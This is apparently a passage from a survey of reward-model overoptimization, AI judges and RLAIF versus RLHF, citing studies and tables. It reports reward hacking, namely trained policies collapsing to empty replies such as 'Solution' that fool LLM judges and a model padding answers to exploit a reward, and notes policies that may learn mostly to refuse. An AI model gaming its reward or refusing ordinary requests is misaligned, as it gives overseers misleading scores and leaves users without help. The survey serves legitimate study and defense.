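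Models trained with DPO and similar methods decline in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements are used as the measure of true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

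Newer work asks how far a given number of labels can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward can't exceed

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where s is the spread of true reward across replies, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a familiar fact about choosing the best of many. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M replies, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about s · √(2 · log N) above the average. If p is 1, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling only from 4.2 to 5.2 times s.

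The law implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one makes exploitation more likely. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Those experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a developer can't simply reuse one method's limit for the other.

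### Which scoring errors do harm

These curves reduce all of a reward model's mistakes to one or two numbers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, separate the mistakes by what they do to training. Their theory covers a single prompt with exact gradients. In its simplest version, the replies share no features, so the logit of each reply changes at a speed of

π(y) · A(y)

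where A(y) is the reply's advantage over the policy's average score. A common reply that is slightly better than average can therefore grow much faster than a rare reply that is excellent.

Suppose the best reply deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The last two columns give the speeds when the scorer is accurate and when it wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1.

| Reply | Starting probability | Speed, accurate scores | Speed, mediocre reply scored −1 |
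|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 10% | 0.160 | −0.002 |
| All others together | 89% | −0.178 | −0.018 |

With accurate scores, the mediocre reply's probability grows about nine times as fast as the best one's. As the mediocre reply becomes dominant, the average score rises towards 0.8, which leaves the best reply with only a small advantage. The policy can stay near that average for a long time, and the paper proves that the delay grows without limit as the best reply's starting probability approaches zero. With the wrong score, training reinforces only the best reply.

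This gives three groups of errors:

- Harmful errors give a bad reply the highest score, or give a common bad reply a score above the policy's average. With the above-average score, the policy may still find the best reply, but it takes longer.
- Harmless errors leave a bad reply's score below the average, or affect a reply so unlikely that it hardly influences training.
- Helpful errors give a common, mediocre reply too low a score. They matter less when the mediocre reply resembles the best one, because learning one then also helps the other.

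The result about unlikely replies holds only for a fixed training time, and the threshold for counting a reply as unlikely shrinks exponentially as that time grows. In a long training run, a rare reply with a very high score can still come to dominate the model's output.

Shang and colleagues tested the theory on four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, training each with RLOO on 13 different reward models. Reward models are usually graded by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons they get right. The team changed this measure to not penalize a wrong ranking when the inferior replies still score below the policy's average. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy. But its correlation with the true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so developers can't yet choose a reward model using such a measure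 alone.

The theory also suggests when partial credit is risky. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints in every reply. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while a reward given only for meeting both taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward usually worked. Starting probability didn't fully explain the results, though, because in some unequal pairs partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The search agents that learned faster from token-F1 than from exact match also show that partial credit can help when full success is rare.

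### Empty replies that satisfy an AI judge

Many AI judges give full marks to replies with no content, which is one of the most harmful scoring errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accepted them even though its prompt included the correct answer.

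The team then gave a range of judges ten replies that contained no answer. Some of the replies were punctuation marks or a blank space, and others were stock openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | A colon | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 77% | 73% | 66% |
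| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64% | 74% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 49% | 67% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29% | 10% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In both model families with two sizes, the larger judge was easier to fool on average. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted the single word "Solution" on 69% of these questions, so a policy that could solve 40% of them would get more reward by writing that word every time, which helps explain the collapse. The 350-million-parameter student that received high rewards from an 8-billion-parameter judge without writing any code had learned a similar shortcut.

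Neither asking the judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote over several verdicts reliably helped. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer, helped considerably. More training worked best. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded replies and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined set to act as judges. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the ten empty replies on the questions in the table, and its verdicts on 500 normal replies still agreed closely with people's.

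Much of that resistance came from training on the ordinary graded replies. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model without the fragments, accepted only 0.1% of the empty replies on these questions. Adding the fragments made a clearer difference on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where it cut the acceptance rate for a colon from 11% to 3% and for a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%. The ten test replies weren't among the fragments, so the judge had learned to reject more than the examples it was trained on. But ten fixed replies are an easier test than a policy that samples thousands of new replies at every step. The general-purpose judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reject these replies.

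### A perfect checker with a badly weighted reward

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still exploit a reward when the checker never errs, using a task for which a program can compute every correct answer. In the task, a software agent asks to do something, such as send an email, and a security policy allows or blocks the request. The model has to name only the facts that forced the decision.

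Each request has ten features, including the tool, the destination and the user's role. In one example, an agent tries to email data containing credentials to a public website. The policy blocks this because of the tool, the destination and the credentials. Those three facts are sufficient because they force a block whatever the other seven features are, and minimal because no two of them would force one. An answer is exact if it is both sufficient and minimal. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the checker can test every claim against all of them.

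The model is never shown the policy. In each of its thirty turns, it can make either a probe, which shows the decision on an altered request, or a check, which shows whether a set of facts is sufficient. A simple deletion algorithm always works and takes ten checks. It starts with all ten facts, removes each one in turn, and puts it back if the check fails.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, using REINFORCE with the average of four rollouts as the baseline. Their first reward was

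r = 0.10 · answered + 0.05 · unforced + 0.25 · recall + 0.15 · precision + 0.25 · sufficient + 0.20 · exact − 0.01 · probes

"Answered", "unforced" (the model ended the task itself), "sufficient" and "exact" are each 1 or 0. Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer's facts that belong to a minimal reason.

Within 25 steps, exact answers fell from 58% to 33% on 24 requests used to monitor training, while the average reward rose by 0.012. The model had started to pad its answers, raising the average number of unnecessary facts from 0.5 to 2, because the reward penalized a missing fact more than an extra one. When three facts are necessary, for example, the exact answer scores 1.00, an answer with one extra fact scores 0.76, and an answer with one fact missing scores 0.47. Including a doubtful fact therefore raises the expected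 reward if the chance that it is necessary is above about one in three.

The corrected reward put half the weight on exactness and charged for each unnecessary fact:

r = 0.05 · answered + 0.05 · unforced + 0.10 · recall + 0.15 · precision + 0.15 · sufficient + 0.50 · exact − 0.05 · extra facts − 0.005 · probes

Adding one unnecessary fact now cuts the reward from 1.00 to 0.41. Leaving out a necessary fact cuts it to roughly a third, so including a doubtful fact raises the expected reward only when the chance that it is necessary is about half or higher.

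On the 24 monitoring requests, exact answers rose from 63% to 83%. On 64 held-out requests, they rose only from 53% to 56%, a difference of two requests (p = 0.80). The padding result also comes from 24 requests, so it is uncertain too, although the growth in unnecessary facts supports it. In a second run, from a separately trained copy of the starting model, exact answers on the held-out requests fell to 6%. The reward also fell, so that run failed without exploiting the reward.

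Before training, the model averaged 3.5 probes and 25.5 checks per request. Afterwards, it made no probes and used all thirty turns for checks. Arunkumar and colleagues describe this as adopting the form of the deletion algorithm without the judgement about what to check next. A simpler partial explanation is that the reward formula penalises probes but not checks. Training also lasted only 25 steps, with a limit of 15 turns, half the number allowed in the test, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a longer run.

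### Better teachers, and what failed to transfer

Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 148 exact solutions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The team trained other copies of Qwen3-4B on solutions written by the deletion algorithm. They tested the models on the original security policy (64 requests) and on three public policies that these models had never seen (48 requests, or 47 for Claude Haiku 4.5).

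| Model | Exact, original policy | Exact, new policies | Sufficient, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 8% | 85% |
| 148 solutions by Claude | 53% | 50% | 77% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 56% | 54% | 90% |
| 148 solutions by the algorithm | 69% | 40% | 98% |
| 2,000 solutions by the algorithm | 92% | 48% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted only | 81% | 100% | 100% |

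On the original policy, training on the algorithm's solutions worked better than training on Claude's. With 148 solutions each, three runs on the algorithm's solutions reached 69%, 88% and 97%, while three runs on Claude's reached 53%, 41% and 36%. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the difference probably comes from how regular the algorithm's steps are. A small model can copy the same ten checks every time more easily than a search that changes with each request.

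That regularity hurt the students' performance on other policies. The student trained on 2,000 solutions still gave sufficient answers, but fewer than half were minimal. The students trained on the algorithm made ten checks even on a policy with three features. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on 80 of the algorithm's solutions to public policies was exact 92% of the time on those policies but 28% on the original one. Claude Haiku 4.5, told only to remove unnecessary facts, adapted easily to each new policy.

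The strongest student also couldn't improve through reinforcement learning. Its four rollouts for each request always earned the same reward, so after 21 steps it had received no updates. All these results come from one base model and one hand-written training policy.

### Remedies

The common advice is to use a KL penalty or to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect. A KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The reward model's score was higher at that distance, so the gap between apparent and true quality was wider. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Both remedies also require the developer to know where true quality peaks, which the reward can't show because it keeps rising. With the badly weighted reward, stopping early would have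 meant hardly training at all. In the sign-flip case, the KL penalty made the output worse by keeping it fluent.

Training a new reward model on the policy's latest replies addresses the cause of the fall more directly. If α and β stay the same in every round, the formula predicts that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. In the made-up example with β = 0.2, four rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 1.48 to about 3.5. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction. Each round also needs new labels.

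A reward ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models give a strange reply 2, 2.1 and 6, the average is 3.4 but the lowest score is 2, so the policy gains little by exploiting the third model's mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimization. The method can't help when all the models share a mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same labels. Repeated votes by a single judge have the same weakness. If a judge accepts an empty reply to a particular question 69% of the time, a majority of five independent votes accepts it 82% of the time.

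A second scorer that plays no part in training can be used to detect when the reward has stopped tracking true quality, though it can't raise that quality. Gao and colleagues used the gold model this way, and the exact-checker study used the 64 held-out requests. In that study, a reader who saw only the results on the monitoring requests would have inferred a gain of 20 points. The second scorer should be trained on different data from the first, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A developer who uses the second scorer to choose among many checkpoints also begins to select for its errors, so the final test needs another measure.

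Human spot checks take the least effort of any protection against gross failures. If a share f of replies has a fault that a reader would recognise, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reading thirty replies therefore gives a 96% chance of catching a fault that affects 10% of the output, but only a 26% chance if it affects 1%. A glance at the output during training would have exposed the flipped sign or the one-word replies. A program can also detect failures like the collapse in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' run, where reply length dropped suddenly and KL divergence jumped. However, readers may all miss the same fault, as the labellers who preferred copied summaries perhaps did, and adding more readers like them would not help.

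### Whether exploitation spreads

A model that learns to exploit one reward might behave worse in situations the reward didn't cover. Experiments on small models show that narrow habits can carry over to other tasks. After reinforcement learning with the corrected reward, the 4-billion-parameter model used every turn for checks in all 112 test requests, including the 48 from unfamiliar policies. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on instruction checks also wrote worse replies to ordinary prompts.

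Neither experiment tested whether a model that has learned to cheat on one task becomes more deceptive on others. Gao and colleagues thought their policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

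## Results compared with human feedback and with imitation

A policy can score well on its reward by exploiting it, so comparing automated rewards with human feedback requires a measure independent of both rewards. A fair comparison changes only the source of the reward, so both policies start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and number of labels. The evaluators must not have helped supply either reward. Ziegler and colleagues' test of the Amazon review classifier did not meet this last condition.

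Comparing equal numbers of human and AI labels shows which source gives better labels. But a developer with a fixed budget might be choosing between 5,000 human labels and 50,000 AI labels. The developer could also train the small model to imitate a larger one, which requires no reward.

### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

Lee and colleagues at Google came close to a fair comparison of human and AI feedback. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, to hold helpful conversations and to avoid harmful replies. Every policy and reward model was an Extra-Small PaLM 2. For each task, one reward model learned from people's choices between paired responses, and another from PaLM 2 Large's choices between the same pairs. The datasets held 92,000 pairs for summaries and over 40,000 for each conversation task. They then trained one policy with each reward model, using the same reinforcement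 learning procedure.

Three human raters per prompt ranked the summaries and the helpful replies from best to worst. The table shows how often they preferred one policy's output to another's, with the length-corrected rate in brackets.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
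| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. A small real difference is still possible, because the study collected ratings for only about 2,000 prompts in total. If one comparison used 500 of them, the 95% confidence interval around a 50% win rate would run from about 46% to 54%.

The length correction matters because raters often prefer longer text. The RLAIF policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, the RLHF policy's 161 and the SFT model's 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. On summaries, the correction removed more than half of each policy's lead over the SFT model. It barely changed the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, whose summaries were about equally long.

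On the harmlessness task, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The gap between RLAIF and RLHF was significant. The harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

The equal results on summaries and helpfulness are a little surprising, because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On held-out summaries, they matched human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The human-trained reward model may have scored higher because the held-out choices came from the same dataset as its training labels, so it may have learned those labellers' habits as well as what makes a good summary.

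The RLHF policy also depended slightly on AI judgement. The team chose the final version of each policy by having a language model compare four high-scoring checkpoints with the SFT model, and then reading about a dozen examples themselves.

### Smaller judges, mixed labels and cost

Most of the gain on summaries didn't depend on a large judge passing on abilities that the small policy lacks. After the length correction, people preferred the policy's summaries to the SFT model's in 59% of comparisons, whether the Large or the Extra-Small judge had labelled the pairs. When the Extra-Small judge scored rollouts directly, the rate was 65%, or 74% without the correction.

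Adding AI labels to human ones didn't help. People preferred the policy trained on both kinds of label over the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that wasn't significant. Lee and colleagues suggest using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the new policy's replies.

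*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines the two sources differently, by having people and AI models curate the preference data together. Its reward model improved policies based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on all four scores from three benchmarks, and by more than an earlier reward model did. Because the data and the reward model both changed, these results don't show how much combining the two sources contributed.

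AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling a pair of summaries using GPT-4's 2023 prices, although their own judge was PaLM 2. Each call uses 830 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and generates 61 tokens of reasoning at $0.06 per thousand. Each pair needs two calls, one for each order of the summaries, which together cost about $0.06. A human label costs about $0.67, based on 304 words of reading at $0.11 per 50 words. Labelling all 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. The estimate excludes the cost of training the annotators and setting up the AI judge.

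*HRLAIF* (2024) found a much wider cost gap. Ranking nine replies to one prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and roughly ¥150 with human annotators, nearly 500 times as much, partly because three people labeled every pair. GPT-3.5's labels were significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A more elaborate procedure raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and cost ¥0.03 more per prompt.

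### How far the Google result carries

Lee and colleagues, who first released their results in 2023, used one closed model family for both the judge and the policy. They tested short summaries and chat replies, so their results provide little evidence about long reports or specialist advice. RLAIF matched RLHF on tasks where RLHF worked, but on a fourth dataset neither improved meaningfully on the SFT model after the length correction.

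Later work has mostly cited this comparison instead of repeating it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still relies on it for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue. No one seems to have published a repeat using an open small model and human raters. Newer studies include human ratings of policies trained on automated rewards, but no RLHF policy for comparison.

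In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained policy over its starting model in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting model in 13.3%. For the human majority, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. The human raters declared more ties. With ties excluded, they favoured the trained policy 85% of the time, and the AI judges did so 83%. The test was small and the raters weren't experts, so the paper treats it only as a check on the direction of the result.

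People and AI judges can also disagree about a particular reward. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared 3-billion-parameter policies on 150 prompts, with the models' names hidden from the raters. People and the AI judge ranked the policies similarly, except that people gave a lower rank to the policy trained with GRM, a general reward model that had mainly rewarded longer replies. Among the trained policies, people most preferred the one trained with PrefBERT, another automated scorer, and ranked it above a policy trained by SFT alone.

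### DPO and RLOO on a model of half a billion parameters

A policy can learn from preference pairs with DPO or through a reward model and reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning*, Han and Zhang (2025) compared the two methods on the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained three reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled preferences, and used each with RLOO. One was based on DeBERTa, a model built for reading text, and the other two on the smaller DistilBERT.

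| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT, all weights | 49.5% |
| SFT, LoRA | 57.5% |
| DPO, all weights | 60.5% |
| DPO, LoRA | 66.5% |
| RLOO, DeBERTa reward | 69.5% |
| RLOO, the two DistilBERT rewards | 53.0% and 53.5% |

Another reward model, with 70 billion parameters, judged the replies to 200 test prompts. No people rated them, and the paper doesn't specify whose replies each policy had to beat. The study therefore can't show how AI feedback compares with human feedback. Changing the reward model moved RLOO's win rate by at least 16 points, while the best RLOO run beat the best DPO run by only 3. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so RLOO and DPO could easily be equally good. With a weak reward model, reinforcement learning scored below SFT with LoRA.

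DPO is also simpler to run, because it needs no rollouts during training, but the fixed replies it trains on resemble the policy's own writing less as training goes on. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared DPO on fixed pairs with methods in which an AI judge assessed fresh replies. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each policy's replies to reference replies, with the average length in characters in brackets.

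| Training | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 67% (160) | 81% (275) | 78% (115) |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 78% (207) | 90% (654) | 84% (45) |
| RLOO | 80% (162) | 88% (379) | 85% (49) |
| PPO | 66% (146) | 73% (185) | 82% (29) |
| SFT on the policy's own best replies | 98% (409) | 88% (502) | 84% (51) |

Training on fresh replies appears to matter more than the choice between DPO and RLOO. On summaries, RLOO beat DPO on fixed pairs by 13 points at almost the same length. However, the datasets came with human labels, so DPO on fixed pairs probably learned from people's choices and the other methods from an AI judge's. If so, the methods differed in the source of their labels as well as in their replies.

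The last row shows how similar imitation and reinforcement learning can be. The policy writes several replies, the judge picks the best, and ordinary SFT makes that reply more likely. This matched RLOO on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its 98% on summaries is less impressive because those summaries were two and a half times as long as RLOO's. The harmless rates also warrant caution because the replies were 29 to 51 characters long, about the length of a one-line refusal. The policies may have learned mostly to decline.

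PPO's poor results here don't settle how it ranks against other methods either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites studies in which carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on harder preference data, especially when the policy needed to explore new replies.

### Imitating the judge

A model that can judge replies can usually write them too. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small model learns more from a strong model's judgements or its replies. They noticed that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write example replies and the stronger GPT-4 to judge preferences. Some of the apparent benefit of AI feedback could therefore come from using a stronger model.

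They tested this on several open model families, including Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. All training prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For AI feedback, they trained each model with SFT on 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. For plain imitation, they used SFT on all the prompts. Limiting SFT to 10% of the prompts reduced its benefit only a little, because performance had nearly levelled off by that point.

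After SFT on GPT-3.5's replies, AI feedback raised most models' win rates by over 10 points. But SFT on GPT-4's replies, with no AI feedback, did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT replies and gave the preferences, the feedback step added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude as teacher and judge.

The evaluation should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model with the same prompt supplied the training preferences and judged the final replies. That makes the success of imitation more convincing. However, GPT-4 may favour text written in its own style, which would help models trained to copy it. Using Claude in both roles has the same problem, and no people judged the replies.

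Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a simulation of 100 possible replies. The same effect appears in a simpler example, where 70% of a small model's replies have a quality of 0.2, almost 30% have a quality of 0.5, and one in 10,000 has a quality of 0.9. The table applies the RLHF recipe's formula for the best policy to these replies.

| | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.9 | Average quality |
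|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29.99% | 0.01% | 0.29 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 10% | 88% | 1.6% | 0.48 |
| Best policy at β = 0.05 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |

A student that perfectly copied a teacher with an average quality of 0.8 would do better than either trained policy. Lowering β further would help in theory, but it would also magnify the effect of the reward model's mistakes, and training might never sample the rare excellent reply.

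This can't be the whole explanation for their results, because each training pair in the real experiments contained one reply from the teacher, so the data did include good replies. Sharma and colleagues also swapped the preference data of two models. Mistral reached a win rate of 68.5% when trained on pairs built with Llama's replies and 71.1% with its own. Llama reached 47.6% with Mistral's pairs and 45.0% with its own. The gain from feedback seemed to depend more on the model being trained than on which model wrote the replies.

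The Google study is partial evidence against this criticism. Its Extra-Small policies improved even when the judge was no larger than they were, so a stronger model can't explain all the benefit of AI feedback. But the study never trained a policy on summaries written by the Large model, and doing so might have worked better than using that model's labels.

Imitation can also be cheaper when a language model supplies the training data. A model often needs more computation to compare two replies than to write one, because it has to read both. At the GPT-4 prices above, writing a 60-token summary of a 500-token post would cost about $0.02, a third of the cost of one AI preference label. People, however, find it easier to compare two replies than to write a good one. Human writers working at scale may produce mediocre examples yet still recognise a better reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore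 warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

In the usual form of distillation, called off-policy, the student copies replies that the teacher wrote in advance, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the replies and the teacher scores them. If T is the teacher, a common score for each token is

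log( T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

If the student gives a token a probability of 20%, the token scores +1.1 when the teacher gives it 60% and −3.0 when the teacher gives it 1%. The sum of these scores over a reply is the KL term from the RLHF objective, with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the frozen starting model. On-policy distillation is therefore a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher provides the reward.

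Scoring every token gives the student much more information than a single score at the end. A wrong 500-token solution gets 500 scores, so even a group in which every rollout is wrong contributes to training. However, the developer needs access to the teacher's token probabilities and has to run the teacher on every rollout.

A stronger teacher isn't always better for a small student. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long reasoning. Similarly, the 4-billion-parameter model that had to explain a security policy's decisions learned its training task better from a simple algorithm's solutions than from Claude's.

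### When a reward still helps

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher. A reward can improve the student further when a check can recognise good answers that the teacher rarely gives. In *JustRL*, answer checks clearly improved 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason by distillation, but the training took millions of rollouts. In the security-policy study, a much shorter reinforcement learning run after imitation brought no clear gain. Together, these results suggest teaching the skill by imitation first, then using a reward if a reliable check and enough computing time are available.

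A reward can also teach a model what to avoid, which example replies don't do directly. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The reward model learned to tell reference summaries from damaged ones, such as summaries that had shuffled words, repeated endlessly or just copied the input. The PPO reward also fell with each token beyond the reference length.

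On news articles, the SFT model's summaries were 42 words longer than the references, while the PPO model's were about one word shorter. The PPO model also scored 0.48 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of summary quality, compared with 0.37 for the SFT model. But a simple script that deleted everything after the first line break raised the SFT model's score to 0.49, so PPO had mostly taught the model when to stop. Such a script works only for faults that a developer can easily describe, and reward training could still be worthwhile for faults that are harder to describe.

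A checker can also help without any further training. Han and Zhang's 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 37% of puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from given numbers. When it wrote several answers and an external checker picked the best, accuracy rose to 81%. Generating several answers slows every response, which is a drawback on a phone, whereas reinforcement learning needs the extra attempts only during training.

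### Choosing a method

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as consistent but more biased. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not bias.

The table's memory figures are for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and use the same assumptions as the earlier memory example. In the table, RLHF uses PPO with separate value and reward models, and training with verifiable rewards uses GRPO without a KL penalty. The label costs for RLHF and RLAIF are Lee and colleagues' estimates.

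| Method | Label cost | Compute | Best use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | About $0.67 per pair | 54 GB, plus rollouts | Qualities that people recognise but can't easily define | Noisy labels, and a reward model that the policy can exploit |
| RLAIF | About $0.06 per pair | 54 GB, or 43 GB with RLOO and a direct judge of 8 billion parameters, plus rollouts | Open-ended tasks on which the judge agrees well with people | The policy learns the judge's biases |
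| Verifiable rewards | One answer or test per prompt, almost free if a program generates it | 24 GB, plus many rollouts | Maths, code and strict formats | No signal when every rollout fails, and no credit for anything the check ignores |
| DPO | Same as RLHF or RLAIF, depending on who labels the pairs | 27 GB, no rollouts | Existing preference pairs and limited hardware | The fixed replies become outdated as the policy changes |
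| Distillation | One teacher reply per prompt | 24 GB for SFT, plus the teacher's computation | Skills that a larger model has and the small one lacks | The student copies the teacher's errors or can't follow its reasoning |

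## Whether automated judgement can replace human raters

In RLHF, people decide what counts as a good reply, apply that standard to thousands of replies, and check whether the trained model meets it. An AI judge might do one of these jobs well and another badly. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, policies trained on AI labels did as well as policies trained on human labels, but the AI judge took over only the labelling. The researchers wrote its instructions, and human raters ranked the trained policies' outputs.

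### Deciding what counts as good

The developer of a support assistant has to decide whether it should be brief or thorough, how much sympathy to show, and when to refuse to help. These choices have no correct answer that a judge could look up. Developers record them in instructions to raters, in written principles or in the weights of a rubric. A language model can draft a rubric or suggest cases the developer missed, but a person still has to accept the draft and take responsibility for the result.

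Every written standard has gaps. If a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, one reply may advise caution and another may encourage the plan. Instructing an AI judge to pick "the more helpful reply" doesn't determine which is better, but the judge will still favour one. That preference comes from the judge's training text, the people who rated its replies and the company that trained it. A small policy trained on the judge's labels learns the preference, even though the policy's developer never chose it.

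Human raters also fill gaps with their own views, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers perhaps did when they rewarded copied summaries. But views vary across a pool of raters, while a single automated judge applies the same view to every pair it compares. If many developers rely on the same few judges, their models will probably have similar preferences.

People can write the standard and leave the labelling to an automated judge. Lambert mentions experiments in which Anthropic let outside groups write their own principles and then trained models on them. Written principles let people see and dispute the choice of values, but the judge still has to interpret them in cases they don't clearly cover.

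Labelling by hand also helps people find faults in the standard. A rater who reads 500 replies can report that the instructions don't cover jokes about illness. A judge that only outputs probabilities for two options does so even when the instructions don't fit the case, so a developer who automates the labelling has to find such gaps by reading samples.

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually measure how well an automated judge applies a standard by how often it agrees with people. That figure means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time is poor if two people agree 95% of the time, but it may be about as good as another human rater if two people agree 66% of the time.

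Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both on ten datasets. The table gives results on five of them for the best of six judges on each dataset and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Task | Two people agree | Best judge matches the majority | Mistral matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two chat conversations (experts) | 66% | 68% | 52% |
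| Rating emotional support for queer youth (experts) | 69% | 63% | 58% |
| Classifying how climate articles frame their subject | 79% | 80% | 66% |
| Judging sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 91% | 78% |
| Naming the relation between two words | 33% | 39% | 17% |

These columns favour the judges because the first compares one person with another, while the others compare a judge with the majority view of several people, which is steadier and so easier to match. The best judge's 68% on chat conversations therefore doesn't show that it was as reliable as a fellow expert. The judges were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

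Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used newer judges and a fairer comparison in *AltRA-Test*. They took panels of three people, replaced one person on each item with an AI judge, and measured how agreement changed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages above. The table shows results for a leading commercial judge and one with 8 billion parameters.

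| Task | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
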